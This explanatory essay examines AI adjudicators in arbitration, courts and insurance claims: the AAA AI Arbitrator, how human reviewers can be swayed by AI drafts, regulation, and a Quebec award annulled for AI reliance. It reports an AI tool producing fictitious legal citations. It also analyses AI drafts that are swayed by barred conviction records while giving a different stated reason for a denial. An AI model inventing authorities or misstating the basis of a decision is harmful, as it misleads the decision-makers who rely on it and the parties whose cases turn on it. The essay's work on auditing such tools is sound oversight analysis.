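The best-documented example belongs to the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that runs private dispute resolution. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the tool opened in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. Both parties must agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page reports cost savings of 35% to 45% and describes this process:

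1. The parties submit their arguments and documents, and check the AI's summaries of them.
2. The AI summarises the whole case, and the parties comment.
3. The AI summarises the key issues, and a human arbitrator reviews and edits the summaries.
4. The AI analyses those issues, and the arbitrator gives it feedback.
5. The AI drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises as needed and signs.

The parties never see the analyses or the draft award.

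The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the human arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting the AI's errors. But under the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the AI makes "a preliminary decision" and selects the arbitrator who will review it. The award is normally due within five business days after the parties' feedback stage. The arbitrator can later fix clerical and calculation errors, but can't reconsider the decision. The parties also agree that neither the arbitrator nor the AAA is liable for anything connected with the case, and that they won't call either to testify about it. The arbitrator is answerable for the award in principle, but a losing party has few ways to find out how carefully anyone reviewed it.

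Character matters less in a dispute between two building companies than in an arson claim. Still, the file may include an email calling the contractor a crook, or a list of old lawsuits, and the rules don't restrict such material. The problem could grow as the tool takes on other work. LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025) reports an AAA executive as saying that the next area would be disputes between health insurers and the providers they pay. Those files could easily include a doctor's old penalty for overbilling.

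Judges use AI less formally. In the April lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner cited surveys suggesting that most US federal judges use AI tools in some capacity. One appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and disclosed the query in writing. Quebec's courts, however, have restricted judges' use of generative AI, according to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026).

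AI use by insurers and benefit agencies is harder to track. In a 2023 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates US state regulators, 70% of home insurers said they used AI or machine learning, or planned to use or explore it. The survey figure doesn't show how many let it decide claims. In 2024 Nevada agreed to pay Google for a system that drafts rulings in unemployment-benefit appeals for a human referee to review. These appeals often depend on whether an employer fired someone for misconduct, so the files are likely to contain many remarks about character.

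### Does a reviewer remove contamination?

A reviewer can catch a wrong date or a misread policy term. Contamination is harder to catch because the draft opinion often doesn't mention the item that caused it. A reviewer who reads that the policyholder's account was "vague" will probably look at the account, find it somewhat vague, and sign the opinion.

In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether defendants were guilty and gave them advice from a supposed AI system either before or after they made their own judgment. Wrong advice made participants less accurate, particularly when it came first.

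Experience with AI doesn't necessarily make professionals more sceptical of it, though they may still be more sceptical than the participants in an experiment. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports a survey in which arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it significantly more than those who didn't. This may only mean that people who trust AI choose to use it. The survey also didn't measure whether people who trusted AI were more likely to approve its mistakes.

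Other reviewers often overrule the tool. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia judges who received a computer-generated risk score before sentencing. The judges systematically departed from the associated recommendations, for example by treating young defendants more leniently. That leniency may be good sentencing policy, but the same freedom to depart from the tool creates a risk that reviewers will act on dislike as well as sympathy.

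On a question of law, the reviewer could even introduce bias into an unbiased draft. In the war-crimes appeal, the general's character seemed to sway the American judges but not GPT-4o. Similarly, a reviewer who has just read about a policyholder's fraud may start looking for an exclusion, even when the tool's draft is correct that the policy covers a fire.

A reviewer who is given the same character material as the tool may make the same mistake. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people with old convictions make doubtful claims. The tool would deny 30 of the claims without the conviction records, but it denies 38 with them. The reviewer reverses two of the eight extra denials but, influenced by the same records, turns three of the 62 approvals into denials. The total is now 39, one more than before the review. A careful reviewer might do much better, but the insurer can't assume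 so without measuring.

### What the reviewer should see, and in what order

The AAA's human arbitrator receives the AI's summary of the key issues before its analysis and its draft. That is better than starting with the draft, but the arbitrator may still adopt the AI's view of what matters. An insurer could borrow the forensic laboratories' rule instead, and have reviewers record their own finding first:

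1. The reviewer receives the screened record for one question, without the tool's summaries, fraud score or draft.
2. The reviewer records a provisional finding and the numbered items that support it.
3. The software then shows the tool's finding and the items on which it relied.
4. The reviewer keeps or changes the finding and records the reason for any change.

The reviewer should never see the removed material, so the person who rules on objections can't also be the reviewer.

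If the reviewer and the tool disagree, the insurer has a reason to look again, though neither is necessarily wrong. The disagreement is useful even when the tool's opinion doesn't show what influenced it. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know about the conviction and finds the policyholder's account consistent with the record will notice that the tool called the account evasive.

Reading the record first takes time, which reduces the savings that made the tool attractive. An insurer could follow the full procedure for every proposed denial and for a random sample of approvals. It can also test how well the review works, for example by giving reviewers 50 faulty draft denials from closed claims, mixed with sound denials. If reviewers approve 45 of the 50 faulty denials, their signatures provide little protection.

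### Laws that could require an audit

Most rules on AI decisions address accuracy and discrimination against protected groups, such as racial minorities. People with old convictions generally aren't a protected group, so a tool could comply with these rules and still count those convictions against them.

The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it helps a court interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and when it does similar work in arbitration and other private dispute resolution. Tools that public authorities use to decide on benefits are also high-risk. The insurance category covers only pricing and risk assessment for life and health policies, so a tool that decides claims for house fires falls outside it.

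Providers of high-risk systems must meet standards of accuracy and check their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can resist relying on it too much. A party could plausibly argue that the right to a fair trial is a fundamental right and that contamination violates it, but the Act has no rule on character evidence as such. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, so a buyer should confirm which date applies before relying on them.

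Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or from an assessment of personality traits. This ban is the part of the Act that comes closest to addressing the propensity inference. An adjudicator that considers a conviction alongside a fire investigator's report doesn't rely solely on such traits, so the ban would rarely apply to it.

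**Proposed US Rule 707.** This addition to the Federal Rules of Evidence would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the reliability standard that applies to experts. The federal courts' rule-makers published it for comment in August 2025. It is not in force and, given the remaining stages, could not take effect before December 2027. It would govern evidence that a party offers in court, not how an AI adjudicator reaches a decision. If an insurer offered a man's computer-generated fraud score at trial, Rule 707 would cover whether the score was reliable. The court would still have to decide under Rule 404 whether the score was just his old conviction expressed as a number.

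**US insurance rules.** In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin on AI, and about half the states have since issued versions of it. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for controlling their AI, including in claims, and should test for errors and unfair discrimination. The bulletin also describes "arbitrary" outcomes as a risk. Refusing a claim because of information that the insurer's own rules exclude seems arbitrary, but the bulletin doesn't specifically require insurers to test for this.

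An older rule may be more useful to claimants. Under the regulators' model law on claims handling, failing to give a reasonable and accurate explanation for a denial is an unfair practice if the insurer does it flagrantly or often enough. If the insurer denied a claim because of the conviction but attributed the denial to a vague account of the evening, its explanation isn't accurate. The rule would cover contamination directly, whatever group the claimant belongs to, if the claimant or the regulator could prove it.

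India's Supreme Court published draft regulations on June 3, 2026. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* describes them as the most detailed attempt yet by any judiciary to separate permitted from prohibited uses of AI in deciding cases. The 57 regulations would keep AI "strictly subservient to human judgment" and make the human decision-maker solely accountable. One would bar anyone from submitting AI output as independent evidence without disclosing that AI produced it. None of these three provisions would require a court to test whether a litigant's past had affected an AI-generated draft. The regulations are written for courts, so arbitrators and insurers would have to adopt them voluntarily.

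Insurers and arbitration services that want an audit for contamination will therefore usually have to require one by contract, as will claimants' groups negotiating with them.

### A Canadian award set aside

A losing party can already challenge an arbitral award by arguing that the arbitrator relied too much on AI. The Quebec Superior Court annulled an award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award over AI-generated reasoning.

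Osman, an adult care provider, and its association sought about $1.2 million from a Montreal health authority for nearly two years in which Osman had places available but received no payment. Their contract allowed 90 days to give written notice of a disagreement, but they gave it almost three years after the authority's final refusal. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the case as late.

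Osman and the association gave the court two reasons to set the award aside. They first argued that the contract's deadline was unlawful. Justice Sheehan rejected this, partly because a Quebec court can't review the merits of an arbitration, even for a mistake of law. They also argued that the arbitrator had handed part of the decision to an AI tool. The parties had chosen him from an agreed list of ten, and they were entitled to have him decide.

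The award itself contained the evidence for the second argument. Sheehan found that every article and ruling the arbitrator used as a basis for his own legal reasoning was fictitious. The reference numbers led to unrelated decisions. The health authority objected that there was no expert evidence of AI use, but Sheehan held that the ordinary civil standard of proof applied and that the false references met it. He concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to check the result.

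The breach did not automatically void the award. Under Quebec law, the court considers how serious the breach was, whether it undermined the integrity of the process, and how far it affected the award. Sheehan thought reading real decisions might have led the arbitrator to reconsider, so the breach had probably affected the outcome. He ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. He also said that arbitrators may use research assistants, translation help and AI drafting tools, and that an award with only minor AI use might be upheld.

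A contaminated award would be much harder to challenge, because its citations could all be real and its reasoning orderly. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without an obvious sign such as invented cases. A human signature makes detection harder still. The Quebec Superior Court distinguished earlier federal rulings about Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays immigration files, because the evidence in those cases showed that an officer had made the decision. An insurer or arbitration service could similarly argue that a person made the decision, even if a reviewer had approved it in a few minutes.

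The law also limits what a party can challenge. If the arson dispute went to arbitration in Quebec, a policyholder who complained that the arbitrator gave his conviction too much weight would lose, because he would be attacking the merits. He would have a better case if the arbitration agreement barred using the conviction to decide who set the fire. Using it would then arguably breach the agreed procedure, and a serious breach is a ground for annulment. No court seems to have decided this point, but the parties can easily include the list of permitted uses in their agreement.

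To make the complaint, the losing party also needs at least notice that AI helped with the decision, the log of removed material, a list of what each session received, and the model version and instructions. The AAA's process would not supply all of this. A party can ask for copies of case documents, but the AAA decides which are confidential, and it doesn't show parties the draft award.

### Rerunning the case without the barred item

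When a jury hears something it shouldn't have, American appeal courts ask whether the error was harmless before ordering a new trial. In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a court must reverse if the error substantially influenced the verdict, or if the court is left in grave doubt about this, even when there is other evidence of guilt. Appeal judges have to imagine what the same jurors would have done without the improper evidence, whereas someone can rerun a case without it on an AI adjudicator and see whether the decision changes.

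Suppose the tool refused the policyholder's claim after reading about his fraud conviction, which the insurer had barred from that question. An independent reviewer runs his file 100 times unchanged and 100 times with a neutral statement in place of the conviction. The tool refuses the claim 62 times with the conviction and 38 times without it. Nobody can tell which of the 62 refusals the conviction caused, but at least 24 of them, the difference between 62 and 38, must have depended on it. The chance that the original refusal depended on the conviction is therefore at least 24 out of 62, or about 39%.

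| Refusals with the conviction | Refusals without it | Minimum chance that the conviction made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 98 of 100 | 97 of 100 | 1% |
| 62 of 100 | 38 of 100 | 39% |
| 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 75% |

Whether the policyholder wins in the middle row depends on who has the burden of proof. If he had to show that the conviction probably changed the result, 39% would not be enough. To guarantee a figure above 50%, the conviction would have to more than double the refusal rate. If the insurer had to show that the error was harmless, it would fail, because a 39% chance that the error changed the outcome is surely grave doubt. The second rule is fairer here because the insurer broke its own restriction and holds all the records. In the first row the error looks harmless, though the tool may have a general bias.

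Because the question is about one claim, the right sample is many runs of a single file, unlike in an audit. Even with 100 runs of each version, the true gap in the middle row could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 37 percentage points. The parties should agree on the number of runs and the neutral wording beforehand, so that neither can keep testing until it gets the result it wants. The reviewer also has to remove any argument that refers to the conviction, or the "clean" version will still reveal it.

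If the error wasn't harmless, the policyholder should get a new decision made without the conviction. Running the tool just once more would be a poor remedy, because it would refuse him again 38% of the time. The insurer could commit in advance to following the majority of the runs without the conviction, which here would mean paying him. If the results are close to evenly split, it would be better for a person who hasn't seen the conviction to decide. Posner also wants a human to decide close calls, because people can then argue with the decision.

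This works only if the insurer can recreate the original conditions, which requires the complete file, the instructions, the settings and access to the same model, which the vendor may have retired. In Quebec, a party has three months after receiving an award to ask a court to set it aside, so an arbitration service there would have to preserve everything for at least that long, and until any challenge ends. If the records or the model are gone, the claimant should still get a new decision, because otherwise an insurer could avoid challenges by deleting its records.

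A rerun tests only the tool's draft, not the judgment of the reviewer who signed it. If the reviewer approved the draft unchanged, the insurer should treat the signed decision as contaminated too. But if the reviewer recorded a finding against the policyholder before seeing the draft or learning of the conviction, that record is good evidence that the error was harmless.
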